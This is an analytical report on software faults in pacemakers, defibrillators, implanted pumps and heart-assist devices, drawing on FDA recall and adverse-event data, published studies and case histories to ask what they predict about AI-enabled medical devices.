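# Software failures in implanted medical devices and what they predict about AI-enabled devices

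## Implanted devices, their software and the rules they are sold under

Pacemakers, implanted defibrillators, drug pumps and nerve stimulators are powered devices that surgeons place inside the body, often for many years. Each contains a small computer whose program controls, for example, when the heart receives a pulse or how much drug leaves a reservoir. A defect in that program can injure or kill the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects reports of such injuries and of malfunctions, and its *MDR Data Files* go back to 1984.

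In newer devices, engineers increasingly use machine learning to fit the behaviour of some parts to data instead of writing it out as rules. The record for these parts is much shorter. Whether the older record can make up for this depends partly on how an implant works and partly on how entries get into the record.

### One heartbeat through a defibrillator

A pacemaker monitors the heart's rhythm and, when a beat is late, sends a small electrical pulse to trigger one. An implanted defibrillator works in much the same way but can also detect a dangerously fast rhythm and end it with a strong shock. Daniel Kramer, a cardiologist interviewed for Harvard Health Publishing's *What you should know about recalls of cardiac devices*, says the devices handle about 100,000 heartbeats a day, which is about 365 million over ten years. A fault triggered by a coincidence of timings that occurs once in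 a hundred million beats would still appear three or four times in a single patient over that time.

The device detects each beat through a lead, a wire that runs through a vein into the right ventricle, one of the heart's two lower chambers. As the muscle contracts, the tip of the lead picks up a voltage of a few thousandths of a volt. The device amplifies and filters this signal, and when the result crosses a threshold, the software registers a beat and records the time. If the threshold is too high, the device misses the weak, chaotic signals of a heart that has stopped pumping. If it is too low, the device counts muscle noise, or the heart's own electrical recovery after a beat, as extra beats, which engineers call over-sensing.

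The software then measures the gap since the previous beat. A gap of 800 milliseconds means 75 beats a minute, and the device restarts its timers. A gap of 300 milliseconds means 200 beats a minute, which is suspect if the clinician has set the device to flag any gap under 320 milliseconds. One short gap proves little, so the software keeps a running count and declares an episode only when, for example, 30 of the last 40 gaps were short. At 200 beats a minute, that takes about nine seconds.

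Even then, a shock may be inappropriate, because exercise speeds up a healthy heart and a disorder of the upper chambers can drive the lower ones fast without much immediate danger. The device therefore also checks how abruptly the rate rose, how regular the intervals between beats are, and whether the shape of the signal matches a stored template of the patient's normal beat. If these checks suggest that the fast rhythm starts in the lower chambers, the device may first try a short burst of rapid pacing, which many patients barely notice. If that fails, or if the rhythm is too fast to wait, the device spends several seconds charging a capacitor, confirms that the fast rhythm is still present, and delivers the shock. It then resumes counting to check whether the shock worked, and stores a record of the episode that includes some of the signal from before and after.

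Every step in this sequence depends on numbers that somebody chose. Engineers fix some in the code, and clinicians adjust others for each patient. Either way the rule is explicit, so an engineer investigating a wrong shock can find the line of code that compares 300 with 320.

### Software outside the body, and pumps

Much of the system lies outside the patient. The clinician's programmer is a computer that communicates with the implant, reads its stored data and changes its settings without surgery. At home, a bedside monitor or phone app collects the same data and forwards it to the clinic. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, by the device security researcher Kevin Fu, points out that remote monitoring changes the whole system because everything able to communicate with the implant must also be trustworthy. Fu had tested this in 2008 with researchers from three universities, using inexpensive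 radio equipment at short range to change the therapy settings of a defibrillator model that hundreds of thousands of patients carried. *Killed by Code* (Sandler, Ohrstrom and colleagues, 2010) cites the experiment in arguing that makers should open their source code to public inspection. The paper comes from the Software Freedom Law Center, which campaigns for open software, but the experiment's result does not depend on that argument.

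An implanted drug pump has a simpler task. It pushes drug from a reservoir under the skin through a thin tube, often into the fluid around the spinal cord, at a rate the clinician sets with a programmer. The programmer's screen is as much a part of the device as the motor, because a pump that delivers exactly what the software commands can still kill a patient if the settings are wrong. Fu describes a patient who died of an overdose after a health professional set the interval between doses to 20 minutes instead of 20 hours, which delivered the drug at 60 times the intended rate. The maker of one such pump recalled a software card because the screen labelled the fields for hours and minutes ambiguously.

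Most insulin pumps are worn on the skin or a belt rather than implanted, and deliver insulin through a fine tube or needle under the skin. In automated pumps, a glucose sensor sends a reading every few minutes. The software estimates how the patient's glucose will change and how much earlier insulin is still active, then adjusts the next small dose. These systems also sense, decide, act and store a record, but no clinician or patient approves each dose.

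### Why an implant is a special case

Replacing an implant or its battery takes an operation, which carries a risk of infection and injury, whereas a nurse who suspects a bedside pump is faulty can unplug it and fetch another. Many patients also cannot do without their implant while they wait for a replacement. Some people with pacemakers have no adequate heartbeat of their own, and a person with a defibrillator may need it at any time without warning.

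A fault discovered after implantation therefore leaves doctor and patient to weigh the risk of removing the device against the risk of leaving it in. Companies often ask doctors to discuss this with their patients, according to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*. The device usually stays in. Kramer notes that clinicians can often reprogram a recalled heart device from outside the body or watch the patient more closely, and that well under 1% of people with a pacemaker or defibrillator have any problem with it in a given year. That is still a lot of people, because so many have these devices. Sandler and colleagues cite a market forecast that about 350,000 pacemakers and 140,000 defibrillators would be implanted in the United States in 2008 alone.

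### Device classes and the routes to sale

The FDA recognises about 1,700 generic types of device and assigns each to one of three classes by risk (*Classify Your Medical Device*). Class I devices, such as manual toothbrushes, are subject to general controls, which apply to every device unless the FDA grants an exemption. These controls require makers to register, follow good manufacturing practice and keep records. For Class II devices, such as clinical thermometers, the FDA can add special controls, including performance standards and patient registries. Class III covers devices that sustain life or prevent serious impairment, including pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, and devices whose risks general and special controls cannot contain. Under the law described in the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, a device of a type that nobody sold before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 also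 starts in Class III by default.

A device's class largely determines what the maker must show before sale. Most Class II devices, and the few Class I devices that need any review, go through 510(k) clearance. The maker argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and does not have to prove safety and effectiveness from scratch. A new kind of device that has no equivalent on the market but poses less risk than Class III implies can go through a separate route called De Novo classification.

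Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route to market. PMA requires "valid scientific evidence" that a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use (FDA, *How to Study and Market Your Device*). But more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade later had serious recalls, according to a JAMA study covered by Craven (2026) in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

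Implanted devices can reach the market by different regulatory routes. An implanted defibrillator needs premarket approval, while a heart monitor that is inserted under the skin and only records can be sold after 510(k) clearance.

### Recalls

The FDA defines a recall as any correction or removal a maker carries out to deal with a device that violates the law, usually because the device is defective, a risk to health, or both. A recalled device does not always go back to the factory, because a correction happens where the device is. A correction can be a repair, a changed setting, a new label or a letter to patients, and for software it is often an update. Makers begin nearly all recalls themselves. They must report to the FDA any correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall when a maker will not act, but it rarely has.

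The agency then ranks the recall by hazard. In a Class I recall, the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death. In a Class II recall, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is slight. A Class III recall concerns a product unlikely to hurt anyone. Device classes are numbered in the opposite direction, with Class III, which includes pacemakers, carrying the highest risk.

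### Adverse event reports

Recalls record what makers did about a problem. Adverse event reports are meant to capture the problem itself: a death, an injury or a malfunction in which a device may have played a part. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* impose these duties:

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
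| Makers | Events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and maker | 30 calendar days |
| Importers | Malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | Maker | 30 calendar days |
| Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | Deaths | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
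| Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | Serious injuries | Maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals have no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and a physician's office has no duty to report at all. Doctors, patients and the public may file reports voluntarily, but more than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Most of what the public can learn about a device's failures therefore comes through the company that sells it.

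The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Each has a narrative and a set of codes that the reporter picks from a list, but the codes do not always identify the cause. The code for a computer software problem appears 11,850 times in the April to August 2026 counts from openFDA, the agency's data service, and the code for over-sensing appears 8,415 times. Over-sensing can come from a broken lead or a badly chosen software threshold, and the code is the same for both.

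According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a MAUDE report does not establish that the device caused the harm, many events go unreported, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports alone. Some reports also combine many events into one summary under exemptions that the FDA did not publicise (Kenner, 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing*). The FDA planned to merge MAUDE into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System in May 2026, but The Capitol Forum's analysts were still using it under the old name in August (*Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data*, 2026).

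### AI-enabled devices

An AI-enabled device is a medical device with at least one function that uses machine learning or another form of artificial intelligence. Its learned component is the part whose behaviour came from data. Engineers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, often millions, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples, such as heart recordings that cardiologists have classified. Under Executive Order 14434, the FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and both terms appear on its pages.

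The FDA authorized 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. By September 2026 the agency's public list had 1,614 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The FDA finds entries largely by looking for AI terms in authorization documents and device classifications, so a device whose maker describes it in other words could be missing from the list.

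Few of the entries are implants, but machine learning is also used on data that implants record. Medtronic's LINQ II is a heart monitor that sits under the skin of the chest and records suspected rhythm disturbances. The recordings go to the company's servers, where a neural network screens them for false alarms and so affects which ones a clinician sees.

Stimulators that respond to brain signals are harder to classify. In February 2025 Medtronic announced FDA approval of a deep brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease that raises or lowers its output as the patient's brain activity changes. It compares a measured signal with thresholds that a clinician sets, so it responds to the patient without having learned anything. This method is much closer to the defibrillator's 320-millisecond threshold than to a neural network.

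Automated insulin dosing falls somewhere in between. The iLet, a worn pump from Beta Bionics that the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with little more than the patient's body weight and adjusts its dosing as glucose readings accumulate. Whether or not this counts as AI, the pump behaves differently after a month of use than on the first day, which raises the separate problem of how a regulator can approve a device that changes after sale.

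Each of these products combines a learned component with sensors, batteries, radio links and clinicians' screens, most of which run on ordinary code. Failures in these parts become public through the same recalls and reports as a pacemaker's, and decades of experience with implants should apply to them fairly directly. It is less clear how far that experience applies to the learned component, because an engineer cannot open it and find the line of code that compares 300 with 320. How well past implant failures predict failures in the learned component depends on what caused them. The lessons may not apply if most were caused by coding errors, but a component fitted to data can also fail because of wrong assumptions about patients or testing that missed the conditions of real use.

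## What recalls, malfunction counts and injury reports measure

Researchers studying the causes of past failures have to use counts that makers and regulators keep for other purposes, and these counts measure different things. In 2023, for example, Medtronic recalled about 350,000 implanted defibrillators that might deliver too weak a shock, or none, to a patient who needed a strong one. *About 350K Medtronic defibrillators recalled*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported 28 complaints, 22 injuries and no deaths as of 18 July.

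The fault in this case is whatever in the device can weaken the shock. A failure is a weak shock, and most patients whose device has the fault will never have one. An injury is the resulting harm to the patient, which also depends on how close help is. The recall is the maker's decision to act, and it covers every device that might have the fault. A recall database therefore shows hundreds of thousands of units for this episode, while an injury database shows a few dozen reports. Very few devices would appear in a count of those that surgeons removed and the maker found faulty, because Medtronic told doctors to reprogram the defibrillators and not to replace them as a precaution.

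### How many devices one advisory covers

*Recalls and safety alerts involving pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillator generators*, published in 2001 by the cardiologist William Maisel and colleagues, was the first thorough count for heart implants. They searched the FDA's weekly enforcement reports from January 1990 to December 2000 for recalls and safety alerts, which they called advisories. They counted only those involving generators, the sealed units that hold the battery and the computer, and left out problems with leads. They found 52 advisories covering 523,145 devices, of which 408,500 were pacemakers and 114,645 were defibrillators.

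Hardware accounted for 35 of the advisories and 280,641 devices, or about 8,000 devices per advisory. Computer errors accounted for 10 of the advisories (19%) but 216,533 devices (41%), or about 21,700 per advisory.

The likely reason is that the factory loads the same program into every unit of a model, so an error in the code is in all of them. A hardware defect often comes from a bad batch of parts or a problem on the production line, and the maker can trace the affected units by serial number. An error in a learned component would also be in every unit if the maker shipped identical copies. But some hardware defects, such as a poor choice of battery, can affect every unit too, and with only ten advisories, one or two large ones could pull up the average.

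Later recalls fit the pattern. *FDA Pacemaker and ICD Recalls* (Chen, 2026), an analysis of FDA data on an industry website, lists five major generator recalls between 2005 and 2021. The one for a software error covered 172,936 units, and the four for hardware covered between 54,688 and 97,413 each. *Pacemaker Recall Exposes National Need for Research and Education in Embedded Security* (Fu, 2017) describes a 2017 recall of nearly half a million pacemakers for a security update. That is close to the total for all 52 advisories of the 1990s.

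A coding fault can be present in every device without making every device fail. Medtronic's medical director, Marshall Stanton, told HealthDay (2001) about a defibrillator recall that covered 1,500 patients, fewer than 50 of whom might need a replacement. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Generators Recalls*, a commentary on the study, the cardiologist DiMarco (2001) writes that a small number of observations triggers most recalls and that few of the recalled devices are defective. This is literally true of a bad batch of parts, where most patients have a sound device. With a coding fault, every patient has the defective program, but only a rare combination of heartbeat, settings and timing sets it off, so the maker cannot identify the patients at risk by serial number alone.

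Advisories are costly even when no device fails. Maisel and colleagues estimated that the 52 advisories led to 1.3 million device checks and 36,187 replacements (about 7% of the devices covered), at a cost of about $870 million. They projected these figures from the action each advisory recommended, so the replacement figure is not a count of operations performed.

### Devices that surgeons removed

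*Pacemaker and ICD generator malfunctions* (Maisel and others, 2006) instead used the annual reports that makers must send the FDA after approval, for 1990 to 2002. It counted a device as having malfunctioned only if a surgeon removed it because of an observed malfunction, the hospital returned it to the maker, and the maker confirmed that it was not working properly.

By that definition, 17,323 devices malfunctioned, 8,834 of them pacemakers and 8,489 defibrillators. Doctors implanted 2.25 million pacemakers and 415,780 defibrillators over the same years. Batteries and capacitors accounted for 23.6% of the malfunctions and other electrical problems for 27.1%. The advisories of 1990 to 2000 covered about 30 times as many devices as the 17,323 that malfunctioned, in a slightly shorter period.

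The study expressed its rates as removals for confirmed malfunction in a year per 1,000 devices implanted in that year:

| | Pacemakers | Defibrillators |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 9.0 | 38.6 |
| 1996 | – | 7.9 |
| 2001 | – | 36.4 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | – |
| Average, 1990–2002 | 4.6 | 20.7 |

These figures divide the failures in a year by the number of devices implanted that year, so they are not quite failure rates. A pacemaker implanted in 1994 that failed in 2001 counts against the implants of 2001, and the figure can fall just because doctors implanted more devices that year. This effect does not easily explain so wide a gap between the two kinds of device.

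For software, the definition of a malfunction matters more than the choice of denominator. Suppose a pacemaker's program sometimes misjudges the interval between beats, and the maker writes a corrected version. A nurse at the clinic installs it by holding the programmer's wand over the implant. Because the device is neither removed nor returned to the maker, the case is not counted, even if the patient had fainted several times before the update. The easier a kind of fault is to repair from outside the body, the more of it this method misses. The small share of software faults among confirmed malfunctions is therefore weak evidence that software was reliable.

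The study attributed 61 deaths to malfunctions, 30 in pacemaker patients and 31 in defibrillator patients. This total is best read as a minimum, because the study counted a death only if someone witnessed it, the malfunction led to it immediately, and the manufacturer confirmed the malfunction. DiMarco notes that when a device fails in someone who depends on it, doctors may attribute the death to the heart disease that made the device necessary.

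### Why software recalls were small in a wider sample

A third study seems to contradict the first. In *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) studied recalls of all kinds of medical devices from 2006 to 2011. They took 13,413 records from the FDA's recall database and merged those that gave the same reason, leaving 5,294 recalls. They searched the written reasons for 461 computer-related words, which turned up 4,200 recalls, and kept 1,116 after reading through them. Searching other fields for software terms added 94.

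The resulting 1,210 computer-related recalls covered about 12 million units. The last column here is simple division:

| Part at fault | Recalls | Units | Units per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 778 (64.3%) | 2,303,441 (19.2%) | 3,000 |
| Hardware | 179 (14.8%) | 4,228,133 (35.2%) | 23,600 |
| Battery | 70 (5.8%) | 2,385,613 (19.8%) | 34,100 |
| Sensors, displays, speakers, connections | 41 (3.4%) | 276,601 (2.3%) | 6,700 |
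| Other or unclear | 142 (11.7%) | 2,831,048 (23.5%) | 19,900 |

The average hardware recall was about eight times as large as the average software recall. Among heart implants in the 1990s, by contrast, computer-error advisories were nearly three times as large as hardware advisories. Uncertain classification cannot explain this difference, because even if every recall in the "other or unclear" row were a software recall, the software average would rise only to about 5,600 units.

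The mix of devices explains it better. A coding fault is in every copy of a product, but some products exist in few copies. One software recall in the sample, for a surgical instrument that its main system failed to recognise, covered 11 units. Alemzadeh and colleagues give totals by type of device for the recalls they judged critical to safety. Thirteen recalls of linear accelerators, the large machines that deliver radiotherapy, covered 4,415 units, an average of about 340. Fifteen recalls of image-processing systems, where the examples given were all software faults, averaged about 1,000 units. Infusion pumps, which hospitals buy in large numbers, averaged 63,000 units per recall, and their faults included hardware and batteries as well as software.

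The same breakdown includes two recalls of implanted defibrillators, both listed under software, which together covered 170,542 units. The only pacemaker recall was for hardware and covered 40,164. Three recalls are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with the 2001 study. The size of a recall depends first on how many units are in use, and then on the type of fault, which determines what share of those units the maker has to include. Pooling scanners with pacemakers obscures the effect of fault type, because the two products differ in how many units are in use.

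The apparent size of the software problem also depends on the measure. Software caused 64.3% of computer-related recalls, but only 14 of the 42 computer-related recalls in Class I and 14.7% of recalls of all kinds. Makers addressed 623 of the 778 software recalls with a new version or a patch, so a count of removed devices could leave out many of them. In eight cases makers also used a software update to address a hardware fault, so the remedy doesn't reliably indicate the cause.

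### More faults or better detection

Maisel and colleagues found that advisory rates rose between 1995 and 2000 for both pacemakers and defibrillators. Medtronic, which said it had half the market, objected to treating the increase as alarming. In a statement reported by BioWorld, the company attributed the increase to better diagnostics, since newer implants monitor themselves and can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Stanton said that FDA actions on Medtronic's devices had involved just over 101,000 patients, and that only about 30 of them (0.03%) had a device removed.

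Maisel gave HealthDay another explanation, that the devices had become more complicated. Stanton agreed but said the self-monitoring was part of the added complexity. HospiMedica reported that the researchers had themselves acknowledged closer FDA scrutiny as a possible cause. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the headlines implied.

The 2006 figures provide a rough test of whether better detection alone explains the rise in advisories, since in that case advisories could rise without any rise in confirmed malfunctions. Pacemakers roughly fit this pattern. Their advisory rate rose in the late 1990s, while removals for malfunction fell to their lowest level in 2002. Defibrillators do not fit it, because their removal rate more than quadrupled between 1996 and 2001, and more than half of all their malfunctions since 1990 came in the last three years of the study.

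One weakness of the test is that better diagnostics could raise both counts, because a defibrillator that signals a failing battery gives doctors a reason to remove it. A shift towards reprogramming could likewise have lowered the pacemaker figure. Medtronic's reply still looks plausible for pacemakers but, at best, incomplete for defibrillators.

The same dispute arose a decade later over medical devices in general. Annual recalls rose by 97% between fiscal years 2003 and 2012, to 1,190, according to *CDRH Report* (2014), a summary of FDA figures by the patient-safety organisation ECRI. The FDA attributed the rise to greater awareness among makers and its own efforts to improve safety. The National Center for Health Research's *Medical Device Recalls Nearly Doubled in a Decade* reports that an FDA official also said recalls were growing more slowly than the industry, but could not say how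 many devices or patients they covered. Without those numbers, nobody outside the agency could check the claim. A rise in recalls of AI-enabled devices could be interpreted in the same two ways.

### Missing denominators and missing reports

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures, the number of devices in use and how long they have been in use. The 2001 study reported advisories as a rate, with 16.4 per 100 patient-years for defibrillators and 6.7 for pacemakers. These figures make sense only if the study counted each affected patient's device separately. On that reading, a new advisory affected about one defibrillator patient in six in an average year. The study of 1,210 computer-related recalls did not have the data on devices and time in use needed to calculate a rate, and neither does MAUDE.

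Chen found 558,223 MAUDE reports from 2015 to mid-2026 for pacemakers, defibrillators and their accessories, including 8,166 reports of deaths. Annual reports rose 80%, from 33,017 in 2015 to 59,545 in 2025. It is impossible to tell from the database whether the devices became worse, more patients had them, or remote monitoring picked up more minor events. The product with the most reports was a clinician's programmer, which is not implanted, and the most common entries for the effect on the patient recorded no symptoms or no known consequence.

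One way around the problem is to count models instead of units. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that 68 of 193 high-risk devices, more than a third, had serious recalls. This proportion has a known denominator, but a model with a dozen recalled units counts as much as one with half a million.

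Events that nobody reports are harder to correct for. The FDA has recognised this problem, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2023 an FDA inspector visiting the maker of a warming blanket learned that some blankets had overheated and burned patients, and that the maker had not reported the burns as the law required.

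The gaps also vary by type of device. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 13 safety-critical recalls of linear accelerators but only five computer-related adverse event reports for them, none involving an injury or death. For implanted defibrillators they found two such recalls and reports of 293 deaths and 14,281 injuries. Part of the difference must come from how many people carry a defibrillator and how ill they are. Still, software failures would look rare in radiotherapy to a researcher who used only adverse event reports, and rare in defibrillators to one who used only recalls. Publicity can also inflate the numbers, since media coverage of a recall prompts people to report more.

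### Recent counts for heart devices

GAO counted 3,934 recalls of all medical devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Cardiovascular devices had the most of any specialty, with 619, of which 84 were Class I. This group includes heart valves and many other products that are not implants with software. A narrower study found 137 Class I recalls of cardiovascular devices from 2013 to 2022, with a median of 7,649 units each, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024). Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval* reports a median of 13.5 incidents and two injuries where the recall notice included safety reports. Only 31.2% of the devices in the study were implantable.

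Chen's June 2026 count is the newest one limited to pacemakers, defibrillators and their accessories. It includes 637 entries in the FDA's recall database. The FDA attributed 69 of them (11%) to software design and 120 to device design. Several entries can concern the same fault. In 2025, for example, a single software update for Boston Scientific's Accolade family of pacemakers produced 27 Class I recalls because each model had its own, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*.

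Duplication is just as heavy elsewhere. For *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (2026), Ren, Baruffini and colleagues gathered 956 notices published by makers and regulators in 20 countries from 2014 to 2024. Removing repeats left 121. The researchers first classed eight of the problems as software. Another 50 notices updated earlier ones without reporting a new problem, and tracing these back to the original problem raised the software total to 24, about 19% of the whole. Computer errors made up the same share of advisories in the 1990s, but the methods differ too much to conclude that the share has held steady.

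The Accolade pacemakers show how uncertain any such share is. A battery problem can push them into Safety Mode, a limited backup state, and Boston Scientific has tried to prevent this with successive software updates. The correction of March 2026 followed related recalls in December 2024 and August 2025, so anyone adding up recalled units will count many of the same pacemakers more than once. By 18 March the company had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The remedy is new software, but the FDA's recall record lists the cause as a nonconforming material or component. That is a reasonable description of a bad battery, but it means a search for software causes would miss the case.

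## The kinds of software fault found in implants and pumps

When a manufacturer blames software for a recall, the mistake can have happened at several points. Programmers work from a specification, a statement of what the software has to do. If the code does something else, the device has a coding fault. Code that follows the specification exactly can still fail if the specification is wrong or leaves out a situation that patients get into. A device with sound code can also hurt someone because a person entered the wrong number or chose the wrong setting, sometimes because the screen was confusing.

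Only coding faults lack a close counterpart in a learned component, because its maker still has to decide what the component should do, which patients it is for, and what the clinician will see.

### Thirteen classes of fault

*Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) was an early attempt to classify software faults in medical devices. Wallace and Kuhn, who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched the FDA's recall records and found 383 software-related recalls from 1983 to 1997. Each record briefly described the problem and sometimes its cause, which was enough to identify the type of fault in 342 cases.

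Logic faults, which are errors in how a program decides what to do under given conditions, made up 43% of the 342 faults. One patient monitor had slots for two cartridges. If the second cartridge detected an artifact (a false signal), the monitor could no longer sound its alarm for readings below the set level. Each cartridge may well have worked properly alone. Another device always set its status to "off" after a power cut, which gave the operator false information.

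Calculation faults made up another 24%. Some programmers had copied a constant wrongly into the code, and others had rounded too early or let a number outgrow the memory set aside for it. Sometimes the arithmetic was right but the result was useless, as when a program drew a chart with intervals of the wrong size.

The other eleven classes were much smaller:

| Class | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
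| Change impact | 6% | An upgrade brought back a defect from at least two versions earlier |
| Data | 5% | Invalid input made the system fail |
| Requirements | 4% | The specification did not cover exceptional conditions |
| Omission | 3% | The finished product lacked a vital function |
| Timing | 3% | Two processes that depended on each other fell out of step |
| Quality assurance | 3% | The maker did not validate a change to the software |
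| Interface | 2% | The software did not communicate properly with an external device |
| Initialization | 2% | On its first run, the program failed to store values it needed for the next |
| Configuration management | 1% | Someone revised the wrong master copy of the program |
| Fault tolerance | 1% | Heavy use made the program fail |
| Other | 3% | A typing error in an algorithm made two devices incompatible |

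### Why the logic class is so large

The logic class is large partly because of how Wallace and Kuhn sorted the cases. Suppose a device responds wrongly when two readings reach their limits at the same moment. The specification may have omitted this case, the designer may have overlooked it, or the programmer may have coded the condition incorrectly. Wallace and Kuhn could rarely tell which from the recall descriptions, so they filed most such cases under logic, where the failure appeared. The 4% for requirements is therefore a minimum. If only a fifth of the logic faults began in the specification, the requirements share would triple.

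Fu argues that the problems behind adverse events are often in place before anyone writes code. The supporting table gives one accident for each stage of engineering, from requirements to maintenance, so it illustrates the range of causes but cannot show how common each one is. Sorting the accidents also involves judgement. In one case, an infusion pump read 20 mL as 200 mL because a key bounced. Fu lists this under human factors, but another engineer could reasonably call it a coding fault.

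The 342 faults also came from every kind of device with software. Radiology accounted for 30% of the software recalls and cardiology for 21%, and the cardiology group included monitors as well as pacemakers. None of the failures caused a death or serious injury, so the shares may be different for failures that did. Only 109 of the descriptions had enough detail to show what conditions set off the failure, and nearly all of those failures would have turned up in fairly simple tests. Many of the other descriptions gave the cause only as "software error".

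Medical device recalls of all kinds totaled 2,792 in fiscal years 1983 to 1991, and 165 of them, or 6%, involved software. Wallace and Kuhn's 383 software-related recalls cover 1983 to 1997, a period for which they give no total of all recalls. Sandler and colleagues wrongly combine the two figures, giving 383 software-related recalls out of 2,792 for 1983 to 1997, which would be 14%. They also wrongly describe the 21% share for cardiology as a share of implants.

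Fu makes a smaller slip by applying the 6% to the whole period up to 1997. That figure is then the baseline for a claim that the software share nearly doubled, to 11.3% in 1999–2005. The comparison still works if the baseline is 1983 to 1991. Wallace and Kuhn counted about 18 software recalls a year up to 1991 and about 36 a year afterwards, even though their later data were not quite complete. They suggest that the spread of software in devices may explain the rise.

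### Code that did the wrong thing

Some recalls are documented in enough detail to trace a fault through to the patient. A vagus nerve stimulator is an implant that treats epilepsy or depression by sending electrical pulses to a nerve in the neck. In November 2017 its maker, LivaNova, told doctors to stop using its Model 3000 programmer with four models of the implant. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall VNS Therapy Programmer, Model 3000 v1.0 System* (2018), the programmer could miscalculate some values it stored in the implant.

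The implant would deliver a different current from the one the doctor chose on the screen. Some patients could get painful stimulation and others too little to help. In one model the implant could disable itself, leaving the patient without treatment. The battery indicator could also drop suddenly from 100% to 25% when the battery was fine.

No sensible specification would require a current other than the one the doctor chose, so this is one of the clearest coding faults in the public record. Even here, a programmer may have copied a wrong formula from a design document. A design error of that kind is very unlikely to explain another of Fu's cases, in which a buffer overflow shut down an infusion pump. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the memory set aside can hold. The patient received too little drug, the pressure inside the skull rose, and brain death followed.

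### Code that followed a poor specification

The Accolade pacemakers show a different kind of fault. Boston Scientific intended their backup state, Safety Mode, for critical failures. According to Cardiovascular Business, a pacemaker enters Safety Mode after three restarts within 48 hours and then needs replacing. This rule is reasonable for a pacemaker with a failing computer, because simple backup pacing is safer than a program that keeps crashing.

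The rule works badly when the battery's internal resistance has risen. Such a battery may still hold charge, but its voltage dips when the device draws extra current, and a deep enough dip restarts the computer. Three such dips in two days have the same result as a serious breakdown, and the patient loses full pacing and faces an operation. The August 2025 software update was meant to stop this battery condition from triggering Safety Mode outside the clinic, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0088-2026*, a copy of the agency's record.

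Judging from these accounts, the code counted restarts correctly. The faults were in the battery and in a requirement that treated any three restarts as a critical failure.

Abbott's HeartMate 3 is an implanted pump that helps the heart's main pumping chamber and runs from a controller outside the body. Clinicians can connect a tablet, the HeartMate Touch, to the controller and stop the pump with a sequence of commands. If someone unplugs the controller before the sequence finishes, the tablet's app keeps the remaining commands and sends them to the next controller that connects, which may belong to a different patient. The commands then stop the pump if it is running and start it if it is stopped.

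Abbott's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) attributes eight such events over three years to users who disconnected a cable before the sequence finished. Three happened during surgery and harmed nobody, according to the company. The other five happened at clinic or hospital visits, where an unexpected stop could make a patient faint. The FDA's *Abbott Recalls HeartMate Touch Communication System for Unintentional Pump Start and Stop* reports eight injuries and no deaths. It also notes that users get no warning that a stop command is still queued, although the controller sounds an alarm once the pump is off.

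The fault probably lay in the requirements, unless the specification already contained a rule for a lost connection and the programmers failed to implement it. Abbott's explanation makes this a use fault, and the users did depart from the instructions. But people unplug cables early in any busy hospital, and software that controls a heart pump needs a rule for when that happens. The obvious one is to discard unfinished commands. Abbott's remedy was a software update as well as a reminder to wait.

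### Misleading screens

In the overdose that Fu describes, a health professional set the dosing interval on Medtronic's SynchroMed, an implanted drug pump, to 20 minutes instead of 20 hours. Clinicians set the pump with a programmer called N'Vision, which ran software from an application card. Several delivery modes required a duration or an interval. The FDA (2004) wrote in its notice of the August 2004 recall that users had entered hours in the minutes field, and that patients had died or been injured from overdoses.

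Set to a 20-minute interval, the pump gave 72 doses a day. The patient passed out while driving, crashed, and later died after the family withdrew life support. FDAnews' *Medtronic Recalls Infusion Pump Software Cards* (2004) reported two deaths and seven serious injuries as of late September 2004.

The pump's code delivered what the clinician had asked for, so the immediate error was one of use. But when several trained people make the same mistake on the same screen, the screen is more likely to be the cause. Whoever specified this one had not allowed for a clinician thinking in hours. The trade publication Clinica, in *Medtronic recalls software application cards*, called the problem a labelling fault.

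A better requirement might have limited the damage. Fu gives the example that a pump should stop if the dose exceeds the patient's prescription. Here, that rule would have needed a second source of information, because the pump's only record of the prescription might have been the number the clinician had just entered wrongly. The software could have required a separate entry for the total daily dose, or stored a safe limit for each drug.

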